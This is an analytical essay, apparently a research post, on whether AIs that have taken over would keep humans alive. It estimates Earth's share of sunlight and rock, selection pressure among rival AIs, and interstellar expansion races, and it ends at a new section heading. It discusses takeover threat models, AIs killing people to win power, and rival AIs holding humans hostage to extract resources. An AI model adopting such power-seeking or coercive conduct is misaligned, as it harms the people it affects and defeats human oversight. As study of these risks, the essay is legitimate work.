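Greenblatt separates three ways in which humans could die after a takeover. AIs might kill people to win power or to keep it. Industrial expansion might kill them as a by-product. Or an AI might actively want people dead, or want to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them. He thinks that a very small concern can do much about only the second, and that it would fail even there under any of three conditions:

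- the AI is impatient, so that a month's delay matters to it by much more than one part in a million;
- several AIs are racing and cannot coordinate, and any one that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources;
- the AI makes a mistake, or never gets round to acting on such a minor priority.

The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because an AI that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 800 parts in a million from a month's delay. The second makes patient AIs behave as if they were impatient, because a month's delay would set an AI back by 56,000 parts in a million in a race where industry doubles every year. By the figures above, the second condition would hold for shelters if growth were fast, and for preserving the Earth at almost any rate of growth. The third does not depend on competition. Greenblatt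 observed that people and organisations almost never carry out extremely minor goals that are unrelated to the rest of what they do, even when those goals would take extremely few resources.

He originally put the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity at about 25%, and the chance that it would kill everyone at 15%. Including the other two routes, he expected about half of all people to die after a takeover and put the chance of extinction at 25%. In a later comment he raised his estimates for expansion to perhaps 35% for killing more than half of humanity and perhaps 25% for something effectively like extinction. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

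These figures rest only partly on AIs caring about humans for their own sake. Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that they would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on humans. He relied more on trade, in which aliens or other distant parties who want humans to survive would reward the AI for sparing them. One reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site put the chance of AIs having any such motive, from kindness or from trade, at no more than 10% to 15%. A reward that arrives after the race can also make up for a month's delay only if the AI still exists to collect it.

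Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%, with a race or war between AIs as the leading cause. Soares replied that one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly, so any fight over resources would be short. If he is right, the race might end before the heat became dangerous, and the winner would lose the same one part in 60 billion by sparing humans as a sole ruler would. That would not make Soares more hopeful, since he doubts that the winner would care about people at all.

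## Rival AIs sharing the Sun

Suppose people are still alive on Earth when industry moves into space, and rival AIs settle the rest of the solar system. Most of the energy there is sunlight, which the AIs might collect with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate satellites that together surround the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson popularised the idea in 1960. Rivals could build a swarm without an overall plan, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that one might grow out of the rising energy demands of many independent groups. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times the power people use today.

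### Earth's share of the light

By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². The share of sunlight that Earth receives is one divided by the other:

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)²

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under half a billionth.

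*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) applies this fraction to a billionaire's fortune to answer people who say that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault will not give a stranger $77 merely because he is so rich. Likewise, an AI with no interest in Earth will not leave a hole in its swarm merely because the Sun is big, since closing the hole would give it slightly more energy for its own purposes.

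Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could buy the sunlight. Trade can benefit a weaker party, but people would have to use $77 of sunlight to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Horses lost their place when cars arrived because their work no longer paid for their hay. Nor would it help if many AIs were easygoing, since others could still want more, just as some people stop working once they have a million dollars and others go on to become billionaires.

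All of this concerns AIs that don't care about humans. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted, and that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so easily. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would power all of them, which is two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with ants, since most people don't give the nearest anthill the little sugar it would need to stay well fed. The comparison with Arnault is therefore about whether AIs will care, and leaves open what happens to those that do.

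Greenblatt's range for slight caring runs from an AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources to one willing to give up a billionth. A billionth would provide twice the sunlight Earth receives, while a trillionth would provide only about a 450th of it. That is still nearly 50 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, several times what they would need in shelters, so it might keep people alive while the Earth froze.

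The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. For Earth to get light from the Sun's whole disc, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 430,000 kilometres in radius that followed Earth round its orbit. The gap would take up 14 millionths of the swarm, which is 30,000 times Earth's share of the light. Nearly all the light passing through it would miss Earth, and collectors further out could catch it. An AI without outer collectors would lose that light unless it closed the gap and lit Earth with mirrors or lamps.

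### Earth as rock

Earth's share of sunlight is smaller than its share of any other resource. If AIs run short of building material instead of sunlight, sparing the planet means giving up a far larger share. The last column of the table applies the time test, assuming that AIs that care about humans give up Earth's share again in every generation.

| Resource that limits growth | Earth's share | Generations for carers to fall from 99% to 1% |
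|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 billion |
| Mass of the Sun | 3 millionths | 3 million |
| Mass of all the planets | 0.2% | 4,100 |
| Rock of the four inner planets | About half | 13 |

The Sun's mass matters only if AIs can lift material out of it. Most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn, and these gases are poor materials for machines. The last row is the worrying one because if two lineages divided the inner planets equally and the carer took Earth as its half, the carer would have almost nothing to build with.

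A swarm probably does not need Earth's rock. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that half of Mercury's mass would make a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, with mirrors half a millimetre thick. Robots could take the planet apart in about 31 years, because each new collector would help to power the work. The mirrors could be much thinner, since a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiff frame would be enough. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) puts the lower limit at about 0.8 grams per square metre, below which sunlight would push the collectors away. At that limit the swarm would have about a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass.

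Larger swarms need more material. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) estimates that a shell one millimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would use about 5% of Earth's mass, and that the whole Earth could form one at 4.5 times that distance. A larger swarm runs cooler, so it can extract more work from the same light. But according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), each unit of mass added beyond a small complete sphere yields extremely little extra work.

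AIs might want Earth's rock for something other than collecting energy, such as building computers or spacecraft. But carers would give up the rock only once, whereas they would give up Earth's sunlight every year. If growth did not depend on rock already owned, a carer could end up with half as much rock as its rival and never fall further behind. The last two rows of the table are therefore upper limits on how strongly selection would act.

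### Heat from the swarm

Earth could become uninhabitable even if the collectors let sunlight through, because they eventually radiate nearly all the energy they catch as infrared heat, and some of it would reach Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a swarm of solar panels would have to lie beyond Earth's orbit for life to continue, and that it would still warm the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts the warming from a complete swarm at 140°C. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, which would warm Earth by less than 3°C but generate only 4% of the Sun's power.

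If carers could protect Earth only by limiting themselves to 4%, they would give up most of the energy they could collect, and the half-billionth would be irrelevant. Other methods may require giving up much less. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* mentions that a civilisation could hide by directing its waste heat away from observers, and AIs could likewise direct theirs away from Earth. How much this would reduce a lineage's output is unknown.

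The rivals would have to do the same. Suppose a group of AIs inside Earth's orbit catches 1% of the Sun's light and radiates the heat evenly in all directions. The simple formula for planetary temperature gives a warming of about 1°C, assuming the Earth absorbs nearly all infrared. A group with 10% of the light would add about 10°C, and the whole swarm about 70°C. A few careless AIs with no concern for humans might therefore be tolerable, but a tenth of the swarm could make much of the planet uninhabitable without intending to.

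### Years or days

When carers give up only sunlight, their share takes 20 billion generations to fall from 99% to 1%. If a generation lasts a year, the Sun will not last long enough for this to happen, because it will shine much as it does now for only about another five billion years. Carers would still hold 91% at the end of that time. If a generation lasts a day, the same fall takes about 56 million years.

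AIs might well copy or update themselves every day, but a generation can last much longer for the purposes of selection. Suppose a lineage rewrites its software daily and owns collectors that last 20 years. It would gain or lose sunlight only when collectors wore out and rivals competed for the vacant places. During one collector's life, the lineage would go through 7,300 versions of its software, each giving Earth a 7,300th of what the lineage gives over the whole period. A generation would therefore last 20 years, and the fall from 99% to 1% would take 400 billion years.

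If carers give up a share *c* of their income, and they and their rivals compete afresh for all the resources *g* times a year, the carers' odds shrink by about *c* × *g* a year. Faster turnover speeds up selection only if it raises *g*. For instance, *g* would be 365 if AIs owned nothing lasting and bid for computing time and energy every morning with the previous day's earnings. A carer that gave up a little of Monday's income would have less capacity on Tuesday and so less to bid with on Wednesday, and the shortfall would compound daily.

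Whether *g* could be that high depends on how quickly AIs could turn income into more capacity. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a collector near Mercury would take about three days to collect as much energy as was used to mine, process and launch its material. But they allow five years to turn the material into a working collector in the right orbit. For AIs to compete daily for hardware, that process would have to be more than a thousand times faster.

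*g* could also be zero. Once every place in the swarm has a collector, and for as long as every AI can hold on to its own places, a non-carer's extra half-billionth of income gets it no more sunlight. It can use the surplus for whatever it values, but the carers' share stays the same.

Copying errors do depend on how often AIs copy themselves. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that digital minds could have extremely short generations, so they could change a great deal in little time. If AIs copied themselves daily, and one copy in a million lost its concern for humans with nothing to restore it, half the carers would be gone in about 1,900 years, whatever happened to the collectors.

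### Who pays

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per generation applies when carers own nearly everything and each contributes in proportion to its income. Earth needs the same amount of light however many AIs provide it, so an AI that provides it alone gives up a much larger share of what it has.

| Who gives up the light | Share of each payer's income | Generations for payers to fall from 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
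| All, in proportion to income | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 billion |
| One of a thousand equal AIs | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 million |
| One of a million equal AIs | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |

An AI that bore the burden alone would start with far less than 99%, so the last column is useful only for comparing the strength of selection. At one generation a day, the times in the three rows are 56 million years, 56,000 years and 56 years. Among two billion equal AIs, one that took on the whole burden would have to give up about nine tenths of its income. If every AI contributed, including those that don't care about humans, none would fall behind.

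The burden on each carer also grows as carers' share of the total shrinks. Suppose carers begin with 99% and always supply all of Earth's light between them. When they hold 10%, each gives up ten times as large a share of its income as at the start. This growing burden roughly halves the time they take to fall to 1%, from 20 billion generations to 10 billion. Some would stop contributing before then. AIs willing to give up to a billionth of their income could supply Earth's light only while they held at least 45% of the total.

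Every AI that cares about humans benefits if the Earth survives, whichever AIs provide for it, so each has a reason to leave the job to others. Those that did so would slowly displace those that provided for it, so selection would favour AIs that sincerely wanted humans to live but contributed nothing.

Humans have solved similar problems without a government to enforce the rules. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, that tried to prevent overfishing in the 1970s by limiting the number of licences, dividing the sea into numbered areas and giving each licensed fisher a starting area by lot. Every day, each fisher moved to the next area. Enforcement was easy because a cheat would be in an area where someone else expected to fish that day. A thousand equal carers could take turns in the same way. Each would give up 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ of its income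 one year in every thousand, and anyone could see from the light reaching Earth whether the AI on duty had done its part.

### When most AIs care and Earth is still lost

Suppose carers hold 99% of the resources and a non-carer that wants more holds the remaining 1%. That 1% is still 22 million times the energy that the Earth receives, and the non-carer could place collectors in the gap or start mining the Earth. Unless the carers act to stop it, people die even though AIs with 99% of the resources still care about them. Selection would not have removed the concern, which could persist indefinitely because it would no longer use any resources once people were gone.

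People could also survive in a swarm where only a few AIs cared about them, if those few could defend the Earth or persuade the rest to leave it alone.

Carers may need few resources to stop a non-carer that wants only sunlight. Earth's share would add only about 45 billionths to the non-carer's energy income, so carers would only need to make taking that light use more resources than it would gain. Earth's rock is a much bigger temptation, because it is about 50 times what a lineage with 1% of the inner planets would own. To protect it, carers might offer the non-carer material from elsewhere, or they might have to guard the planet properly.

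*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a strong enough advantage over humanity could ensure humanity's survival using only a fraction of the resources it had set aside for humans. That may be right for protecting people from accidents and from one another, but the resources needed to protect them from a rival AI depend on how strong the rival is. If carers had to maintain a guard equal to everything the non-carer owned, it would take about 1% of their income, or 22 million times Earth's share of sunlight. At that rate, their share would fall from 99% to 1% in about 920 generations. This estimate is pessimistic because AIs with rivals would need defences anyway, so only the extra defences for Earth would put carers at a disadvantage, and because the non-carer would also have to spend resources on its attack.

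Carers could instead give the non-carer energy equal to Earth's share of the sunlight in exchange for staying away from Earth. They would then lose that amount twice, once to Earth and once to the non-carer, and the extra energy would help it grow. The non-carer's share would rise from 1% to 50% in about 900 million generations, compared with nearly nine billion if the carers only supplied Earth's light. If ten non-carers could each wreck the Earth, each could demand the full amount.

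### Humans as hostages

A threat against humans would be worth far more to a non-carer than the planet itself. Assadi's example of such leverage is North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's. Even before it had nuclear weapons, it had enough artillery aimed at Seoul to make a war too destructive for the South to accept, even if the South could win. A non-carer that aimed weapons at the Earth could hold off much stronger carers in the same way, and the carers would have nothing comparable to threaten.

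A rival AI could also use threats to demand resources from the AIs that care about humans (the carers). It could demand as much as the carers were willing to give up, however little light the Earth uses. Carers willing to spend a billionth of their resources could lose up to that much each generation, and at that rate their share would fall from 99% to 50% in about 700 million generations. If they were willing to spend a thousandth, the same fall would take only about 700 generations. Threats would therefore make selection act most strongly against the AIs that care most, whereas without threats, two carers that supplied the same amount of light would be at the same disadvantage even if one cared a million times more than the other.

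The obvious defence is to refuse the non-carer's demands. If every carer could prove that it would never give in, the non-carer would gain nothing by threatening. Assadi reports the view that advanced AIs could make such commitments credible by modifying themselves, and prove it by sharing their code. He is not convinced, because a system built by machine learning may understand its own workings no better than a person understands their own brain. A non-carer that doubted the commitment might kill some people to test it. Carers could also move some people elsewhere or keep scans of them out of range, which would leave humanity as a whole with less to lose but do less for the people left on Earth.

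Hostage-taking is speculative, and a non-carer might never find it worthwhile. But the half-billionth measures the carers' disadvantage only if rivals leave the Earth alone without payment or threats.

### Ending the competition

Selection happens only among rivals whose shares of the Sun can change. If one AI ruled the solar system, or if all the AIs bound themselves not to take one another's shares, a concern for humans would no longer put any AI at a competitive disadvantage.

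Assadi's paper discusses this possibility in human terms. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers, so their numbers grew and they won conflicts over territory, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. He uses *value erosion*, a term coined by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, for the risk that competition will permanently destroy most of what could have been good about the future. Just as whales lost their feet, digital minds might lose goals that did not help them compete.

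Assadi sees three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Any one of them might be enough. If all three are absent, he thinks competition will decide the outcome, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent. He offers no estimate, but if each had an even chance of being absent given that the ones before it were absent, the minimum would be one in eight. His paper mostly sets aside the possibility of an AI takeover, but the same three conditions could also prevent an evolutionary future among AIs that had already taken over.

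**A sole ruler.** An AI with no rivals could leave Earth its sunlight for as long as it wanted to. People would then depend entirely on that AI caring about them, with no other AI to turn to if it didn't. Assadi warns that a world government could become a permanent tyranny, and that even one lasting a million years might break up and leave most of the future to competition. A ruling AI could also change its own goals.

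Assadi discusses two ways rivals might come to trust each other to keep an agreement. They could put valuable assets in escrow, which anyone who broke the agreement would forfeit, or they could jointly build robots to enforce it. Trusting a robot that a rival helped to program is risky. In 2015 a programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked entrants to write inspection software that appeared to work properly but would accept fake warheads as real ones. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material. An agreement about the Earth would be easier to check, because the rivals could measure the light and heat that reached it.

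The AIs would also have to coordinate to keep their satellites from colliding. According to Project Dyson's *How Long Does a Dyson Swarm Last?* (2026), the astronomer Brian Lacki calculates that an uncontrolled swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would grind itself to dust in 41,000 years, as satellites collided and the debris hit others. Even with a new generation every day, selection would take more than a thousand times as long to remove a concern for humans that used only Earth's share of the sunlight, so the AIs would have to manage their traffic long before selection removed it. Each AI could do some of this by steering its own satellites, but they would at least need to share information about orbits. Keeping a gap clear for the Earth would add little to such an arrangement.

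**Strong defence.** If no AI could take another's collectors, all of them could ignore small differences in income. Assadi compares this to hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. Secure ownership would not quite be enough to protect Earth, because its sunlight passes through orbits that belong to others, and a non-carer with a well-defended collector between Earth and the Sun could shade it.

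Any of these would preserve only the values that existed when competition ended. Assadi makes this point about humans, and Tyre makes it about AIs, worrying that much of the selection will happen before they learn to cooperate. How much concern for humans is lost in the meantime depends on what AIs give up for it. Suppose rivals need a thousand years to reach an agreement and a generation lasts a day. If the AIs that care about humans give up only Earth's share of the sunlight, the ratio of their resources to those of the other AIs falls by less than 0.02% over the thousand years. If they also have to spend 1% of their income on guarding the planet, their share of all resources falls from 99% to 1% in two and a half years.

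## Rival AIs racing to distant galaxies

The solar system is a tiny part of what AIs could eventually own. Ord estimates that the reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies, or some 2 × 10²¹ stars, and as far as astronomers can tell nobody has claimed any of them. If the first AI to reach a star can keep it, small differences in speed could decide who ends up with most of these stars. A lineage slowed slightly by caring about humans might then lose almost all of them to a rival that didn't care.

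### Only the fastest stay at the edge

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to predict how space colonists would behave without knowing anything about their biology or culture. In his model they travel as *seeds*, craft that land at a star or another place rich in resources, build industry there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star across light-years, so each star goes to whoever lands first.

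A colony that has built up resources *R* can launch *R* ÷ *C* seeds, where *C* is the amount each seed uses. Many seeds fail on the way because they break down or collide with dust. If the colony must launch *A* seeds for one to arrive, it founds *G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*) new colonies. Waiting longer to launch raises *R* but delays the next jump, while flying further covers more distance but raises *A*.

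Suppose that colonies at the very front had a *G* of two. One of them could pull ahead by launching slightly earlier or aiming slightly further, though this would lower its *G*. Its descendants would then form the front. Lineages keep giving up spare seeds for speed until they have none left, so *G* at the front settles at exactly 1. A star there might send out a trillion seeds, of which one, on average, founds a colony.

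Colonists who spend part of a star's resources on anything other than seeds launch fewer of them, or launch them later, and fall behind. After enough rounds, the colonists still at the frontier have whatever values keep them there. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A lineage that set aside something for humans at every stop would be among the first to fall behind.

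The argument assumes that colonists differ, act independently, and race for long enough that selection favors some over others. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter about the next million years, Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. A strong government could prevent the race by keeping all colonists alike, but it would have to act early, because no threat or reward from home can catch up with colonists of varied aims once they are far enough away and moving fast enough.

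According to the chapter, if every colonist cared only about the race, most stars behind the front would hold wreckage and abandoned industry. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay at stars already far behind the front. Hanson writes that competition selects against this "only weakly". He also expects settled stars to be easy to defend, since an invader would spend far more on the voyage than it could gain. Whoever settles a region first could therefore hold it indefinitely, and what they do with it would depend on accidents of how their goals were written.

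Earth orbits the star furthest behind the front of expansion, so selection at the front is weak evidence of how the AIs still living around the Sun would treat people.

### The weight of a kind instruction

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that selection would be weak even at the edge of expansion. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time from nearby stars. The *Eudaimonians* want to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives, while the *Locusts* want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman concluded that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can race at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies and start creating those lives afterwards.

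He estimated that a probe able to rebuild an industrial civilisation would need an AI, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to do something kind on arrival might add a billionth to that data. Since data is only a small part of the probe's mass and of the work of building it, the instructions might slow the journey by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99.

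A billionth of an exabyte is a gigabyte, which is roughly enough to store one person's genome and more than enough for an instruction to leave Earth alone. It couldn't hold scans of eight billion people, but colonists a billion light-years away don't need to carry those. Shulman added that the probe might need only an order to obey messages sent after it. Messages can travel at light speed, so if the probe travels a billion light-years at 99% of light speed, a message could leave 10 million years after it and still arrive with it, ignoring the expansion of space.

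The trillionth looks cautious for a large probe. Researchers have stored data in DNA at around 200 petabytes per gram, a density at which a gigabyte weighs about five billionths of a gram. A gigabyte of instructions would add only about one part in 10¹⁷ to the mass of the 500-tonne self-copying machine that Armstrong and Sandberg considered. In a probe of a few grams, the same gigabyte could exceed a trillionth of the mass. But at 99% of light speed, with the launch energy held fixed, adding a given fraction to the mass lowers the speed by only about a 57th of that fraction.

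A trillionth of 10 billion years is 3.7 days. That delay would lose the Eudaimonians a galaxy only if a rival's probe arrived there in the few days before theirs. If arrival times typically differed by a thousand years for unrelated reasons, such as launch dates and collisions with dust, the delay would lower the Eudaimonians' chance of winning each galaxy by about four in a million. If the probes were nearly identical and their arrival times typically differed by only a year, it would lower that chance by about 0.4 percentage points.

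Shulman's second argument was that the race has an end, because the expansion of space puts everything further than about 16 billion light-years out of reach. If there were always more stars to claim, any handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond. But with a speed handicap of a trillionth and starting points ten light-years apart, the slower side would fall ten light-years behind only after travelling 10 trillion light-years, more than 600 times the distance it could reach.

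He also thought that digital goals would resist mutation, since colonies can compare copies and correct errors. The numbers support this for accidental errors. A 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from a file and compared with the original's, misses about one random error in 10⁷⁷, so undetected errors would be negligible even across 10²² colonies. But a checksum doesn't protect against colonists who deliberately rewrite their own goals during a journey of billions of years.

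Hanson commented on the post that the plan works if colonists first compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a star only when it is too far behind to affect the race. He said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

### How many rounds the race lasts

Shulman's Eudaimonians want most of the universe for their purposes, whereas a carer wants a tiny share of it for people on one planet. Under the time test, giving up that share is a very small handicap. A lineage that grows from one star to 10²² stars grows by about 51 e-foldings. Using Ord's count of galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each, gives 49, so the exact number of stars hardly matters. If carers gave up a constant 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of their growth, equal to Earth's share of sunlight, their odds against non-carers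 would fall by about two parts in a hundred million over the whole expansion.

The true figure is smaller, because Earth needs light from only one star. Once a lineage owns a million stars, Earth's share of its energy is a millionth of what it was at the start. These shrinking shares total about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the whole expansion, about fifty times less than the constant rate gives.

Measuring growth by a lineage's final size leaves out the seeds that died, and in Hanson's model nearly all of them die. A colony that launches a trillion seeds has grown by about 28 e-foldings even if only one seed survives, and a slightly slower rival launches slightly fewer. If lineages crossed 10 billion light-years in jumps of 10 million, they would make a thousand jumps and go through about 27,600 e-foldings. The table shows what remains of the carers' odds in each case, assuming they give up the same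 share throughout.

| Share of growth given up | Odds left after 51 e-foldings | Odds left after 27,600 e-foldings |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.999998% | 99.999% |
| A millionth | 99.995% | 97% |
| A ten-thousandth | 99.5% | 6% |
| 1% | 60% | about 10⁻¹²⁰ |

Hanson's race therefore selects against a concern for humans that uses a ten-thousandth of each colony's growth, although a simple count of stars would show little selection against it. A concern that uses half a billionth would still face almost no selection unless lineages gave up that share at every jump and made billions of jumps. Jumps of five light-years over the whole distance would reduce the odds by a factor of tens of billions, but there are hardly any stars between galaxies to jump to.

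There may be far fewer jumps than a thousand. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation that already spans the stars could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. In their plan, one solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe copies itself on arrival and sends the copies to every star in that galaxy, so the process takes only two rounds of launches. The first round would take six hours, the figure in the paper's title, using the full power of a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and about 11,000 years in their most pessimistic case. An AI that cared enough to leave Earth its sunlight would finish about 10 microseconds late in the six-hour case and less than three minutes late in the 11,000-year case.

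The two accounts differ on whether a probe can survive the trip. Hanson assumes that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that at 50% or 80% of light speed, two probes per target are enough for one to get through, because the space between galaxies contains so little matter. Space within a galaxy is much dustier, so launching straight from the Sun might be harder. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, most of the competition is over once the probes have left, and selection acts for only two rounds.

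Selection can be strong even in a race with few rounds. If rivals' probes fly at exactly the same speed, an AI that delays its launch by a month to move people into shelters will reach every shared target a month after its rivals and lose all of them. It could avoid this by launching first and helping people afterwards, which is feasible if a launch takes hours but much less so if it takes thousands of years.

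Rivals might also improve on the plan with probes that collect matter and copy themselves in flight, then spread across a whole galaxy on arrival. A lone probe that arrived 20,000 years earlier would have settled at most a region 20,000 light-years in radius, so the newcomers would take most of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. The probes would compete throughout the journey, so the race would have many more rounds and be closer to Hanson's.

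### When copying the winner fails

Shulman's reply is an early version of strategy-stealing, a term from the mathematics of games. In some games, the second player provably has no winning strategy, because the first player could make a spare move and then use any such strategy themselves. A 2017 post applied the idea to AI, and Christiano wrote about it in 2019. He suggested that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one. The argument is strongest when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which isn't true of a race for galaxies because the racers can destroy much of what they are racing for.

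In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is that two AIs that both want to use the galaxies may waste many of them by racing, although both would prefer to go slower. They can solve this by agreeing to slow down. The second is that AIs with certain values may be worse at competing, in which case an agreement may be impossible because the stronger side doesn't want one.

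His main example is an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wants galaxies for paperclips or for people would never do that. In a simple model, two AIs each own half of one galaxy and compete for another, and each wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total they burn in the race. If both want to use what they own, each does best to burn half of its holdings. They split the new galaxy equally, and each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If one is a locust that burns everything, the other AI does best to burn about 41% of its holdings. That AI ends up with 0.59 of a galaxy, and the locust takes 71% of the new one.

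Burning more resources to travel faster helps less and less as ships approach the speed of light. Getting from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves about 91 million years on a journey of 10 billion light-years. Going to 99.99% multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves about 9 million years. Each further step saves about a tenth as much time as the last and takes more than three times the energy, which an AI has to wait to collect. Greenblatt guesses that racers would reach nearly the highest useful speed with a small fraction of their resources, though he says he hasn't looked into it seriously. A critic replied that even when an AI can't make its ships faster, it can burn resources to send more of them, or to send warships.

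Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values could be at a disadvantage, two of which bear directly on humans. Good agents may have to protect frail biological people, which gives enemies a weak point to attack, and they may refuse to lie, steal or kill when their rivals would do so readily. He also mentions agents that save effort by not caring whether their successors keep their values, and agents that move faster because they reflect less.

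Most of these handicaps weaken with distance from Earth:

| Possible failure | Near Earth | Far from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Locusts burn resources to go faster | Handicaps every AI that wants to use what it owns | The same |
| Frail humans need protection | Handicaps carers, who may also face threats | No effect unless colonists bring people with them |
| Carers forbid themselves some tactics | They can't mine Earth or block its light | No effect if the only rule is to spare humans |
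| Carers check that successors keep the concern | A small amount of work | A small amount of work, with little to show for it |
| Carers delay in order to be careful | Could be large | Nothing new, but any delay at launch remains |

The first row is the one that could remove the concern on a cosmic scale. But locusts would displace an AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that also wants a living Earth equally fast. Wanting to use the galaxies for anything at all puts an AI at a disadvantage against locusts, and a small concern for humans adds almost nothing to that disadvantage.

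Carlsmith thinks strategy-stealing may well fail in important ways, and that the best futures probably require some limits on locust-like values. He finds the necessary degree of control frightening, since whoever imposed it could also use it to stop growth or rule as a tyrant. A commenter on the talk put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%. In that case, AIs that reached a galaxy first could hold it against locusts with a small part of its resources. Because of the remaining 20% chance, the commenter estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people make such claims about space warfare.

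### Whether grabby values win

Jim Buhler argues more generally in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilisations or AIs that control the most space will tend to have values that favour expansion. An agent that objects to "space pollution", for instance, will colonise less than one that enjoys spreading for its own sake. Buhler considers the thesis trivially true, but is unsure how strong the effect is.

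Buhler distinguishes selection among the members of one civilisation from selection between civilisations. Selection among members can have a much larger effect, unless the civilisation fixes its values early, in which case only competition with other civilisations remains. AIs that have taken over and still compete with one another are therefore more exposed to selection than a civilisation with fixed values. But Buhler also gives the best reason to think the effect might be small, which is Shulman's point that agents with very different aims can all colonise first and pursue those aims later. He finds this point thought-provoking but "far from unassailable".

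In a reply to a commenter, he described how a moderate group could lose. Suppose some colonists want to expand only in safe ways and others want simply to expand. If the cautious ones run a separate project, the others outrun them. If they join the faster project to make it safer, they slow it down, and over time the project sheds all but those who don't push very hard for safety. A carer that kept asking its partners to slow down for Earth's sake would be in this position, but one that asked them only to leave one planet alone would give them much less reason to push it out.

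Another commenter observed that physics may limit how much faster the most expansionist civilisations can travel than the rest. If small black holes can power spacecraft, even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel at nearly the speed of light.

Kindness toward any weak creature that exists, which Christiano describes, would be a greater handicap than concern for humans alone. An AI with that kindness might refuse to take over any star that has life around it. If a tenth of stars had life and it spared them all, it would found a tenth fewer colonies in each round. After the two rounds of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, it would have about 19% fewer stars than its rival, and after a thousand rounds it would have practically none by comparison. If only one star in a billion had life, it would have about a millionth fewer stars after a thousand rounds. Nobody knows how common life is,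 or whether an AI that cares about people would care about alien microbes.

### Bacteria and toads at the front

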